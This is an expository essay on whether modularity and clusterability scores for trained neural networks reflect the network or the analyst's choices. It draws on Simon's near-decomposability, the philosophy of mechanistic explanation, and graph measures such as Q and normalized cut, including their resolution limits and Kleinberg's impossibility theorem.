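# Measuring modularity, clusterability and synergy in trained neural networks: do the scores depend on how the network is divided?

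## Parts, integrated systems and what a tool-independent measure would be

Modularity is the extent to which a trained neural network divides into groups of components that do separate jobs and depend little on one another. Most of the evidence about it is indirect. Researchers apply an interpretability tool, a method for working out what happens inside a network, and see whether they find recognisable parts. A smaller body of work tries to measure modularity directly, with a score computed from the network's connections, its activity or its response to damage. A good score would let people compare two networks, or judge whether a search for parts is worth the effort. But researchers must first decide what the candidate parts are and how to weigh the links between them, and the score may depend more on those decisions than on the network.

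### Neurons, weights and heads

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Philosophers and psychologists also call it a connectionist network, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes its elements as neuron-like and highly interconnected. Each element, called a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common rule, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. Given the inputs 3 and 4, it computes 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so its activation is 1. Given 1 and 4, it computes 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so its activation is 0. Activations change with the input, but the weights are fixed after training.

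Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's answers. Nobody assigns a function to any neuron, so people have to find out after training whether the network has parts with functions.

The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons are 1,000 numbers, which together give a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in this activation space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and it may track something that no single neuron tracks, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Image networks have channels, which are sets of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have attention heads. For each position in a sequence of words or word fragments, a head computes how strongly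 to draw on the other available positions, then combines information from them in those proportions.

Researchers often ablate a component to find out what it contributes. They replace its activation, usually with zero or with its average over many inputs, and see what changes. If ablating a group of neurons ruined a model's French but left its arithmetic intact, that would be evidence that the group contributes to French.

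### Near-decomposability

Most modularity scores are based on an idea that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon named near-decomposability in 1962: parts interact much more strongly within groups than between groups. He saw this pattern in organisms, firms and molecules.

Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The rate *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the heat flow from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference between them. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. In a square table of these rates, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large entries fall into blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Every entry outside the blocks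 is below some small number ε.

For example, two adjacent rooms might each be divided by a partition into two cubicles, with each cubicle touching one cubicle in the other room through the shared wall. Suppose the heat-exchange rate is 1 per hour across each partition and 0.01 per hour across the wall. One room's cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the other's at 10 and 0. After three hours, the two cubicles within each room differ by about 0.02 degrees, while the rooms' average temperatures still differ by almost 19 degrees. After ten days, the averages differ by less than 0.2 degrees.

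Simon stated the general result as two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through aggregates. For example, once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room describes the whole building. Both propositions follow mathematically from the block form of the table, so the structural property has a definite meaning for behaviour.

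The definition does not fix ε, and Simon's chemical example shows that the choice of ε changes what counts as a part. He puts the energy of a covalent bond, which holds a molecule together, at 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and that of a hydrogen bond, which links one water molecule to the next, at about 10. A cutoff just under the covalent bond energies divides water into single molecules, while a cutoff below the hydrogen bond energy groups those molecules into larger clumps. Neither division is wrong, and which one is useful depends on whether the chemist is interested in combustion or boiling.

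Simon also suggested that complex systems without this sort of hierarchy may largely escape human understanding. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical or whether it looks hierarchical to them because they miss the parts that aren't. He did think evolution favoured the first explanation, since complex things arise much faster from stable pieces that already exist. That argument is weaker for a neural network, because training usually adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling the network from working pieces.

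### Localization, simple and complex

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson used Simon's idea to describe how biologists find mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the book was the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a philosophical movement that sees scientific explanation as the discovery of mechanisms. The biologists in its case studies relied on decomposition and localization. Bechtel and Richardson define decomposition as the attempt to tell apart the functional and structural components of a system, and localization as assigning specific functions to specific structures.

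Both procedures are heuristics, which Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* describes as research shortcuts that are efficient, fallible and systematically biased. These two narrow the search by assuming that the system is nearly decomposable, and their errors follow a pattern when it isn't. In Ylikoski's causal wording, a system is nearly decomposable if interactions within a subsystem matter more for the properties of its components than interactions between subsystems do. If a system meets this condition, a scientist can study one subsystem at a time.

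This work produces three kinds of model, which *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates mainly with research on language in the brain. Simple (or direct) localization assigns a whole activity to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Complex localization divides the activity into tasks and assigns each to its own component. Carl Wernicke did this in 1874 with several language-related tasks, assuming that processing runs forward from one area to the next. Once researchers discover feedback between the components, they have what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system.

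A system with feedback can still have specialised parts. Bechtel's first example is James Watt's governor for the steam engine. As the flywheel speeds up, a pair of arms swings outward and moves a linkage that partly closes the steam valve, which slows the flywheel. Cause and effect run in a circle, yet the arms, the linkage and the valve do recognisably different things. Their tasks also differ from the steps that a computer program for the same purpose would follow, and Bechtel takes this as a warning against deciding what the tasks are before looking at the machine. His second example is a 1991 model of the macaque visual system with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible. Despite these connections, neuroscientists still assign colour, shape and movement to different regions. Dense wiring alone is therefore weak evidence that a system has no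 specialised parts.

In Bechtel's usage, the parts of an integrated system keep their own functions. The debate about trained networks concerns a stronger sense of the term, in which a system's behaviour depends so much on the interaction of its parts that nobody can credit any part with a separable function. The essay *Emergence in the brain, Part II* considers the possibility that brain regions have no well-defined function of their own, and that two or more of them carry out a basic function only by working together.

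Bechtel and Richardson placed connectionist networks outside the three categories. The ninth chapter of *Discovering Complexity*, on "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, is in a separate final part, after the chapters on direct localization, complex localization and integrated mechanisms. They held that when a system resists decomposition, scientists can still explain it mechanistically, by the interactions among many simple components, without giving each component a function.

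Four years later Bechtel stressed the other possibility. He cited a network that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991 out of three separate subnetworks and a gating network that selects among them. The system was trained to report either what a letter was or where it was. A subnetwork without hidden layers (layers between input and output) came to handle the "where" task, and one with hidden layers the "what" task. Bechtel emphasises that this division of labour arose during learning, but the engineers had supplied the boundaries between the subnetworks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether training would produce boundaries in an ordinary network, where nobody has drawn any.

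### When a tool finds no clean parts

Interpretability researchers study networks roughly as biologists have studied cells and brains. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* explicitly recommends investigating complex AI systems as one would investigate organisms, using methods that include functional decomposition and localization. This approach runs into difficulty when researchers look for parts and don't find them.

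Suppose a researcher looks for the part of a language model that handles grammar, and finds that ablating any group of neurons slightly impairs everything the model does. The model may be an integrated system with no such part. The part may instead be a direction spread over thousands of neurons, so ablating neurons was the wrong way to look for it. Or the researcher may be looking for the wrong thing, because "grammar" is a single name for several unrelated jobs.

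Biologists face the same ambiguity. In Ylikoski's account, when a localization fails, either the decomposition was wrong or it did not go far enough, and continual failure can lead people to rethink the phenomenon itself. He quotes a proposal that "the visual system" is a collection of more or less independent modules rather than a system, and that most of these modules have nothing to do with building a conscious picture of the scene. Bechtel and Richardson write in their opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, that "failures of localization can be as revealing as successes," but a failure does not by itself show what caused it.

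Philosophers have mostly left the matter to be settled by the track record of scientific explanation. Ylikoski would start to worry about near-decomposability if attempts at explanation failed repeatedly, but thinks cognitive neuroscience is too young to justify that worry. *Holism Without Tears* likewise leaves it to the successes and failures of psychological theories to show whether cognition is holistic in a way that blocks explanation. But *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, a sequel to a 2013 paper by Silberstein and Chemero, argues that context and global constraints already make localization and decomposition fail in most complex biological systems. It also argues that this failure is not an artifact of the network methods scientists use to study those systems. Defending that second claim requires a way to separate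 properties of the system from properties of the method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the best-developed statement of this worry for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that explanations of networks are theory-laden, meaning that they depend on the concepts and assumptions the interpreter brings. Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of "features", each meant to stand for one concept. Anyone who uses one assumes that features are sparse (few are active at a time) and linear (each corresponds to a direction in activation space). Particular designs add their own assumptions, for instance that no feature is typically both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that interpretation happens only at some chosen scale of precision,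 and that the definition of precision is a further choice.

A conclusion about a network's structure is tool-relative if another reasonable method would lead to a different one. "This model has no clean parts" may be tool-relative, and so may "this model has 10,000 parts", because a sparse autoencoder returns a list of features whether or not the model uses anything like them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the target of explanation is the network's own internal computation, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations. A tool's explanation can therefore be right or wrong, but this standard does not determine how to divide the network into parts. A complete printout of the activations would match perfectly and explain nothing, so an explanation must also compress, and which compressions a person can understand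 depends partly on the person.

A direct score, computed from the network itself, seems to avoid these problems. It would not require features with human-readable meanings or a guess about which tasks to look for. The score would be high if the network has parts and low if it does not, whatever any interpretability tool has found. If an autoencoder then failed on a network with a high score, the autoencoder would be at fault.

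### What somebody has to choose

Simon could take his rates from the physics of heat. Neural networks have no such agreed quantity, so making a table like his requires several decisions first. No score requires all the decisions below, and the last two apply only to certain measures based on information theory.

| Choice | What it settles | Reasonable answers that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Units | What counts as the smallest part | Neurons; attention heads; directions in activation space |
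| Strength of dependence | Which number links two units | The weight between them; the correlation of their activations; the effect of ablating one on the other |
| Partition | Which units belong together | The grouping with the best score; a grouping by known task |
| Baseline | What makes a score high or low | The same network with shuffled weights; an untrained network |
| Estimator | How to get the number from limited data | More or fewer test inputs; finer or coarser rounding of activations |
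| Target | What the information is about | The next layer; the network's output; the correct answer |
| Redundancy function | How much information two sources share | Several competing formulas |

A small example shows how these decisions affect a score. Four neurons *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* form a chain, with a link of strength 8 between *a* and *b*, one of strength 2 between *b* and *c*, and one of strength 8 between *c* and *d*. If *a* is grouped with *b* and *c* with *d*, 16 of the 18 units of strength, or 89 percent, lie inside groups. If *a* is grouped with *c* and *b* with *d*, the share is zero. Putting all four into one group always gives 100 percent, so that result is worthless. The scores used in practice correct for this. The modularity score Q subtracts the share expected in a comparable random graph, and the normalized cut divides the strength leaving each group by the total strength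 attached to it.

The share of 89 percent looks high, since shuffling the three strengths among the three links gives an average of 67 percent. But one shuffle in three gives 89 percent again, so the comparison proves nothing for a graph this small. The strengths are also open to question. If neuron *a* has an activation of zero on every input, its weight of 8 transmits nothing, and somebody who counts only links that carry a signal will leave that link out.

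A partition also assumes that each unit belongs to exactly one group. Ylikoski points out that localization in biology does not require this, because several processes can use the same brain region. If a neuron contributes equally to two tasks, any partition misdescribes it, and a low score may reflect the rule against overlapping groups more than a lack of specialisation.

Estimators are a problem mainly for measures based on information. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and a simple way to estimate it is to sort each neuron's activations into bins and count. If two neurons are unrelated, their true mutual information is zero. But with 1,000 recorded inputs, the estimate averages about 0.06 bits with 10 equally filled bins per neuron, and about 0.3 bits with 20. The error arises because few inputs fall into each combination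 of bins. Corrections exist, but the analyst has to choose one.

Synergy is the information about a target that several sources carry only together. Measures of it depend on the target and on a redundancy function, a formula for the information the sources share. Shannon's information theory does not supply this formula.

### Celsius, Fahrenheit and the thermometer in the sun

None of this makes a score arbitrary by itself. Temperature requires choices too, and nobody concludes that heat is a matter of opinion.

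Two rooms are at 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, or 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The first room is warmer on either scale. The rates in Simon's building are also the same on either scale, since they refer to heat flow per degree of difference and the size of the degree cancels out of the equations for how the temperatures change. A fixed formula converts one scale into the other, and any statement that stays true after the conversion is safe to make about the rooms. "Twice as warm" does not stay true, because the ratio is 2 in Celsius but 1.36 in Fahrenheit, and it depends on where each scale puts its zero. On the Kelvin scale, whose zero has a physical justification, the ratio is about 1.04.

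Other choices have no conversion formula, so somebody has to say which reading answers the question and give a reason. Two towns can rank in opposite orders depending on whether the thermometers are in the sun or the shade, because a thermometer in the sun responds to sunlight as well as air temperature. Whether 20 degrees counts as hot depends on whether one compares it with January or July. If a mercury and an alcohol thermometer are both marked at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided evenly in between, their readings will differ by several degrees near the middle, because the two liquids expand differently.

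The choices behind a modularity score include both sorts. Multiplying every link in the four-neuron chain by 10 leaves the 89 percent unchanged, much like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Using the effect of an ablation instead of the size of a weight is more like moving the thermometer. It may reverse which of two networks scores higher, and no formula will convert one result into the other.

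### Three tests

Someone who claims that a score describes the network, and not the way an analyst divided it, can put the claim to three tests.

The weakest requirement for a tool-independent measure is invariance under re-description, which means that the score stays the same when the network is written down differently but its input-output function is unchanged. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large on every input, but the neurons it feeds receive exactly what they received before. A score that changes under this rescaling depends on how the network is written down.

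A measure of internal structure should be invariant only to rewritings of the same computation. Two networks can produce the same outputs but compute them differently, for example if one adds by carrying digits and the other looks up stored answers, and the measure should distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation reproduces the outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the steps in between. Rescaling a neuron is clearly a rewriting. A change of basis, which mixes the activations passing between two layers and unmixes them at the second, is harder to classify, because anyone who regards neurons as the real parts will object that the mixing destroyed something.

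Agreement across defensible choices is a stricter requirement. The analyst varies the units, the strength of dependence, the baseline and other choices, within the range that somebody could have justified before seeing any results, and checks whether the conclusion holds. The conclusion is a comparison, such as "network X is more modular than network Y" or "this network is more modular than its shuffled copy", since the raw numbers need not match. Two scores may disagree because they measure different real properties, as weight and volume can rank parcels differently, and then they should not both be called modularity. Scores may also agree because they share a mistake. If they all take neurons as units, for example, their agreement does not test that choice, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the variables that matter in a network are generally not neurons.

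The most demanding test of a score is whether it predicts the effects of interventions. Near-decomposability in Simon's building was interesting because of the two propositions about behaviour. The definition of a graph score does not guarantee anything similar for a trained network, so experiments have to establish the link between score and behaviour. If a score puts two groups of neurons in separate modules, then ablating one group should mostly leave the other's function intact, and should disrupt it less than ablating a random group of the same size would. On a smaller scale, the conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt for saying that activations represent a property include both correlation with the property and a drop in performance when the information is removed. The test means little unless the interventions it predicts played no part in computing the score, because a score built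 from ablation results will agree with those results.

Even a clearly successful prediction supports less than it may seem to. Neuropsychologists have long valued the double dissociation, in which damage at one site impairs task A and spares task B, while damage at another site does the reverse. Many took this pattern as proof of two separate pathways until Plaut and colleagues produced double dissociations in single connectionist networks in 1996. Bechtel accepts that the pattern alone does not show totally separate pathways, but adds that these networks can produce it because different parts do different work. On his reading, a successful prediction of this sort is evidence that components contribute differently. Near-decomposability also requires that the components interact only weakly. Testing that would take a separate experiment that alters the activity of one component and measures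 how much the other changes in response.

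## Graph modularity and normalized cut

Researchers who treat a trained network as a graph have borrowed two scores from other fields, the modularity score Q and the normalized cut (n-cut). A large literature, mostly about social, biological and computer networks, describes what can go wrong with both.

### The two formulas

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a weighted graph, each edge also has a weight, a number that is larger for stronger links. For a neural network, the nodes might be neurons and the edge weights might be the absolute values of the connection weights.

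A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its members' degrees. An edge inside the group counts twice towards the volume, once for each end, while an edge that leaves the group counts once. The whole graph therefore has volume 2*m*, where *m* is the total edge weight.

Newman and Girvan introduced Q in 2004. For a partition into *k* groups, let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the edge weight inside group *i* and *d<sub>i</sub>* the group's volume. Then

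Q = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [ *e<sub>i</sub>*/*m* − (*d<sub>i</sub>*/2*m*)² ]

The squared term is the share of edges expected within a group by chance. If every edge were cut in half and the halves were rejoined at random, each node would keep its degree, and the probability that both ends of an edge land in group *i* would be about (*d<sub>i</sub>*/2*m*)². A single group containing every node has Q = 1 − 1 = 0, and no partition reaches 1.

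Shi and Malik proposed the n-cut in 2000, for dividing images into regions. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of the edges that leave group *i*, then

n-cut = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>*/*d<sub>i</sub>*

The n-cut is 0 if no edge crosses between groups and *k* if every edge does. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) interprets the n-cut divided by *k* as a probability. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to it in proportion to edge weight, this is the probability that the edge leads out of the group. Rejoining the edge ends at random would give an n-cut of about *k* − 1 whatever the sizes of the groups, so a value for two groups should be compared with 1, and a value for twelve groups with 11.

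Suppose two triangles, *abc* and *def*, are joined by an edge from *c* to *d*, and all seven edges have weight 1. Each triangle has three edges inside it and a volume of 7, so splitting the graph into the two triangles gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.357 and an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286.

| Partition | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| *abc*, *def* | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| *ab*, *cdef* | 0.122 | 0.700 |
| *a*, *bcdef* | −0.041 | 1.167 |
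| *ab*, *c*, *def* | 0.194 | 1.643 |
| *abcdef* | 0 | 0 |

Merging two groups never raises the n-cut, so the analyst has to fix *k* in advance, whereas maximizing Q can also determine the number of groups (last row).

For two groups, if one has a share *p* of the total volume, then Q = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − n-cut). Q is therefore positive exactly when the n-cut is below 1, and for a given n-cut below 1 it is highest when the groups have equal volume.

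*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that minimizing only the weight of the cut edges often separates a single node from the rest of the graph. Dividing by volume is meant to prevent this, because a lone node then contributes 1 to the n-cut, the maximum for any group. But a small group with strong internal edges and almost no edges to the outside still contributes close to 0. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts near 0 for this reason, and retrained those networks because they thought the score reflected little about most of the neurons.

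### Spectral clustering

A computer can score all 203 partitions of six nodes, but a thousand neurons have far too many partitions to score. Finding the lowest n-cut or the highest Q is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every graph. Spectral clustering approximately minimizes the n-cut. Here are its four steps on the two triangles, with *k* = 2.

1. Build the normalized Laplacian, a square table with one row and one column per node. Row *i* has a 1 in its own column and −*w<sub>ij</sub>*/*d<sub>i</sub>* in the column of each neighbour *j*, where *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the edge between them and *d<sub>i</sub>* is now the degree of node *i*. Multiplying the table by a list of numbers, one per node, replaces each number with its difference from the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers.
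2. Find the lists that this multiplication merely rescales. These are the eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are the eigenvalues. Keep the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The smallest is always 0, for a list with the same number at every node. In the two triangles the next is about 0.205, and its list runs 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1 from *a* to *f*.
3. Read off each node's entries in the *k* eigenvectors and use them as coordinates. Node *a* lands at (1, 1), *c* at (1, 0.59) and *d* at (1, −0.59).
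4. Group the points with *k*-means. This algorithm starts with *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Here it returns the two triangles, since points from the same triangle are at most 0.41 apart and points from different triangles at least 1.18.

The method works because an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue has similar entries at strongly linked nodes. If a graph consists of *k* unconnected pieces, exactly *k* eigenvalues are 0, and all the nodes in a piece get the same coordinates. When a few weak edges join the pieces, the coordinates shift only a little.

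A network can be divided by one criterion and scored by another. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) group neurons by spectral clustering and then score the groups with a version of Q that allows for negative weights.

### An approximate partition and an exact bound

We can see why spectral clustering may miss the best partition by writing a partition as *k* lists of numbers, one for each group. In a group's list, each member has the entry 1/√(volume of the group) and every other node has 0. If we square the difference between the entries at the two ends of each edge and multiply by the edge's weight, only edges that leave the group give a nonzero result, and these results add up to the group's term in the n-cut. Minimizing the n-cut therefore means finding *k* lists of this form with the smallest total.

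Spectral clustering drops the special form and allows any numbers in the lists, as long as the lists keep the same length and stay perpendicular to one another (with each node weighted by its degree). This easier problem has an exact solution, the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and the minimum total is the sum of those eigenvalues.

The *k*-means step then has to turn arbitrary numbers back into groups, and the result can be poor. Von Luxburg warns that there is no general guarantee of quality, citing "cockroach graphs", which look like ladders with some rungs missing. In a cockroach graph of 400 nodes, the best even split cuts 2 edges, but a variant of spectral clustering that uses an unnormalized Laplacian splits the ladder lengthwise and cuts 100. The result also depends on where the *k*-means centres start. Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable for large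 image classifiers, and raised the number of random starts from 10 to 100.

The sum of the eigenvalues is free of these problems. Every real partition is among the candidates in the easier problem, so none can have a lower total than its minimum. With the eigenvalues in increasing order,

λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ n-cut of every partition into *k* groups

For the two triangles and *k* = 2, the bound is 0.205 and the best split has an n-cut of 0.286. For *k* = 3, the bound is 0 + 0.205 + 1.167 = 1.37 and the best partition has 1.64. The bound is enough to establish that all three-way partitions are bad, without searching them. A graph of six nodes with an equal edge between every pair is an even clearer case. Its second eigenvalue is 1.2, so every split into two has an n-cut of at least 1.2, above the chance value of 1.

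A high eigenvalue sum therefore shows that the graph has no good partition into that number of groups, regardless of the search algorithm. A failed search does not show this, because the algorithm may have missed a good partition. The eigenvalue result still applies only to the graph as constructed, with its particular nodes and weights.

A low sum is harder to interpret, because the bound can be far too low. In a plain ring of 100 nodes, λ<sub>2</sub> is about 0.002, while the best two-way n-cut is 0.04. The Cheeger inequality limits how far off it can be. For each split into two groups, divide the weight of the cut edges by the smaller of the two volumes, and let *h* be the lowest value that any split achieves. Then

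λ<sub>2</sub>/2 ≤ *h* ≤ √(2λ<sub>2</sub>)

For the two triangles, the inequality is 0.102 ≤ 0.143 ≤ 0.640. The n-cut of a split is at most twice its ratio, so the best two-way n-cut lies between λ<sub>2</sub> and 2√(2λ<sub>2</sub>). For the ring, that is between 0.002 and 0.126. These bounds guarantee a good split when λ<sub>2</sub> is tiny, but they are too far apart to show much when it is moderate. Lee, Gharan and Trevisan extended the inequality to more than two groups in 2014.

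### Random graphs and plain rings

All this concerns whether an algorithm finds the best score. What a good score means is a separate problem.

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed that graphs with no planned structure can have a Q in the range usually read as a clear sign of modules. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) reports the usual threshold as 0.3 or 0.4, and *Discrete Heat Kernels on Simplicial Complexes* (Dakurah, 2025) still gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the range for real graphs.

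They studied random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of an edge. With 200 nodes and a probability of 0.02, such a graph has about 400 edges. Dividing it at random into seven equal groups would put about 8 edges inside each group. The best division typically puts about 36 inside each, or 252 in all, which gives a Q of about 0.49. The two triangles have a Q of only 0.357, although their structure is obvious. The n-cut is also misleading, since the same seven groups have an n-cut of about 2.6, against a chance value of 6.

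Q's squared term corrects for the edges expected to fall within groups by chance, but only for a partition chosen in advance. A graph of 200 nodes has an enormous number of partitions, and some happen to have far more edges within their groups than average, so searching for the highest Q can produce a high score even in a random graph. This effect is weaker in denser random graphs.

A network can have a high Q even without chance variation in its links. Guimerà and colleagues calculate that a ring of *S* nodes, each joined only to its two neighbours, has a maximum Q of 1 − 2/√*S*. A ring of 100 nodes therefore reaches 0.8 when divided into ten arcs of ten nodes, although every node is in the same position and no place to cut is better than any other.

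Their remedy, now standard, is to compare a network's maximum Q with that of random graphs. The comparison is fair only if the same search method is used on both, since a better search would find a higher Q even if the graphs were equally modular.

Whether a neural network looks modular depends heavily on which random graph it is compared with. Suppose a network has ten layers of 100 neurons, and every neuron has an edge of weight 1 to every neuron in the adjacent layers. Grouping layers 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10 gives a Q of 0.44 and an n-cut of 0.68, against a chance value of 2. These scores result entirely from edges joining only adjacent layers. A random graph with the same degrees is dense and has no layers, so its maximum Q would be much lower, and the network would look modular by comparison. Shuffling the weights within each layer, as Filan and colleagues do with trained networks, preserves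 the layers. In this example all the weights are equal, so the shuffled copy is identical to the original and the network no longer looks modular.

A raw Q or n-cut score is therefore weak evidence of modules. A better score than a suitable baseline is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the graph has some structure the baseline lacks.

### The resolution limit

Fortunato and Barthélemy proved that the partition with the highest Q can miss obvious modules. Their example is a ring of 30 cliques, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Each clique has five nodes and ten edges, and a single edge links it to the next clique. Treating every clique as a module gives Q = 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs raises Q to 0.888, so the partition with the highest Q does not treat each clique as its own module.

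Merging groups *i* and *j* raises Q whenever the edge weight between them exceeds *d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*/2*m*, the weight expected if edges were rejoined at random. In the ring of 30 cliques, the expected weight between neighboring cliques is 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 and the actual weight is 1, so merging them raises Q. In a ring of 20 cliques, the expected weight is 1.1, so merging lowers Q. Whether a clique counts as its own module therefore depends on how many cliques the ring contains.

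In an unweighted graph with *L* edges, two modules joined by one edge, each with one edge to the rest of the graph, will merge if both have fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal edges. Modules with more outside edges can merge at sizes up to *L*/4. Fortunato and Barthélemy also tested real networks, including the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons and 2,345 edges. The highest Q they found was 0.402, for four modules. Searching again inside each module gave 15 smaller ones, with a total Q of 0.361. Each of the 15 still had more internal edges than expected by chance.

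One common response to the resolution limit is to search inside each module again, though its inventors do not consider this entirely safe because the second search ignores the links between modules. Berry, Hendrickson and colleagues (2011), in *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting*, change the edge weights before the search. Others multiply Q's squared term by an adjustable constant, with higher values producing smaller modules. However, *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that maximizing this adjusted Q tends to split large modules as well as merge small ones, and that in realistic networks it seems impossible to avoid both errors with one setting.

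The limit is also less general than it first appeared. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) took the same cliques and divided each clique's external edge weight evenly among all the others. Merging two cliques then never raises Q, however many cliques there are. They attribute the limit to the assumption behind the squared term, that an edge could lead to any node. A densely connected neural network may resemble their evenly linked graph more than the ring, although its layers break the assumption in another way.

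The n-cut avoids the resolution limit only because the analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*. If the analyst sets *k* = 15 for the ring of 30 cliques, each group will be a pair of cliques.

The limit matters little to anyone who wants only the score, since the right and wrong partitions of the ring differ by just 0.012 in Q. The maximum Q also grows with the size of the graph, which matters more for comparing networks. Good and colleagues show that it approaches 1 as modules of the same kind are added to an unweighted graph, and they cite a web graph of 118 million nodes with a Q of at least 0.984. They advise against comparing Q across networks without a baseline that has a similar number of modules. The best two-way n-cut also falls, from 0.012 in the ring of 30 cliques to 0.006 in a ring of 60, although the cliques are no more separate in the larger ring. Anyone claiming that a large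 language model is more modular than a small one would need to rule out this effect first.

### Near-ties

Even when the best partition is the intuitive one, many others score nearly as high. Good and colleagues show that in a graph with *k* modules of equal volume and few edges between them, merging two modules lowers Q by at most 2/*k*², which is 0.005 for 20 modules. They put the number of competing partitions at 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> or more. The minimum occurs when the modules form a string, where each of the *k* − 1 connecting edges may or may not be a boundary. For 20 modules, this minimum is 524,288.

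This count overstates the problem somewhat, since it includes partitions with long runs of merged modules and even the single group with Q = 0. But merging up to four separate pairs of neighbours in the string lowers Q by at most 0.02, and there are 2,673 ways to do that (counting the original partition). The more modules a graph has, the less each merger lowers Q and the more partitions have nearly the same Q. So the ambiguity is worst in highly modular graphs, where one would expect the modules to be easiest to identify.

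The competing partitions can disagree even about the largest modules. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of the *Treponema pallidum* bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes in its largest connected part. To test whether the partitions disagreed only about small modules, they kept the nine largest in each partition and merged the rest. If so, the average distance between partitions would have dropped sharply, but it fell by only 0.05 percent.

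When many partitions have nearly equal high scores, the usual response is to collect many of them and trust only what they have in common. Another is to fit a statistical model of how the graph arose, although Good and colleagues expect some such methods to have near-ties too. They also expect more near-ties in dense weighted graphs, which is what most neural networks become when represented as graphs.

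Near-ties help explain why quite different search methods reach nearly the same Q, so a researcher can estimate the maximum fairly well without finding the partition that attains it. The claim that 40 particular neurons form a module needs much more support than an estimate of the maximum. The plain ring of 100 nodes is an extreme case for the n-cut, because 50 different splits into halves all score exactly 0.04 and the choice among them is arbitrary.

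### Kleinberg's theorem

One might hope for a better method that avoids all these troubles. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have three simple properties at once. The theorem concerns clustering functions, which take a set of at least two points with a distance between each pair and return a partition. The three properties, or axioms, are:

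- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
- Richness: every partition is the result for some choice of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances inside clusters and stretching distances between them leaves the partition unchanged.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency cannot all hold. By richness, the clustering method must put every point in its own cluster for some set of distances, and all the points in one cluster for another set. Multiplying the second set by a large enough number makes each distance exceed its counterpart in the first. By scale invariance, the method must still return one cluster. But stretching the distances between clusters in the first set can produce these same distances, so by consistency the method must also keep every point in its own cluster, which is a contradiction.

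A method that takes *k* as given avoids the contradiction by giving up richness, since it never returns a partition with a different number of groups. Minimizing the n-cut with *k* = 12 is one such method, so its result cannot be used to determine how many modules there are.

Maximizing Q does not fix *k* in advance, but it violates the consistency axiom when that axiom is restated for edge weights instead of distances. In the ring of 20 cliques, the best partition puts each clique in its own cluster. Tripling the weights inside ten consecutive cliques should make this partition clearer, but it also raises the total weight of the graph, which lowers the expected weight between two of the untouched cliques from 1.1 to 0.58. Merging neighbours among the untouched cliques then increases Q, although their own edge weights have not changed.

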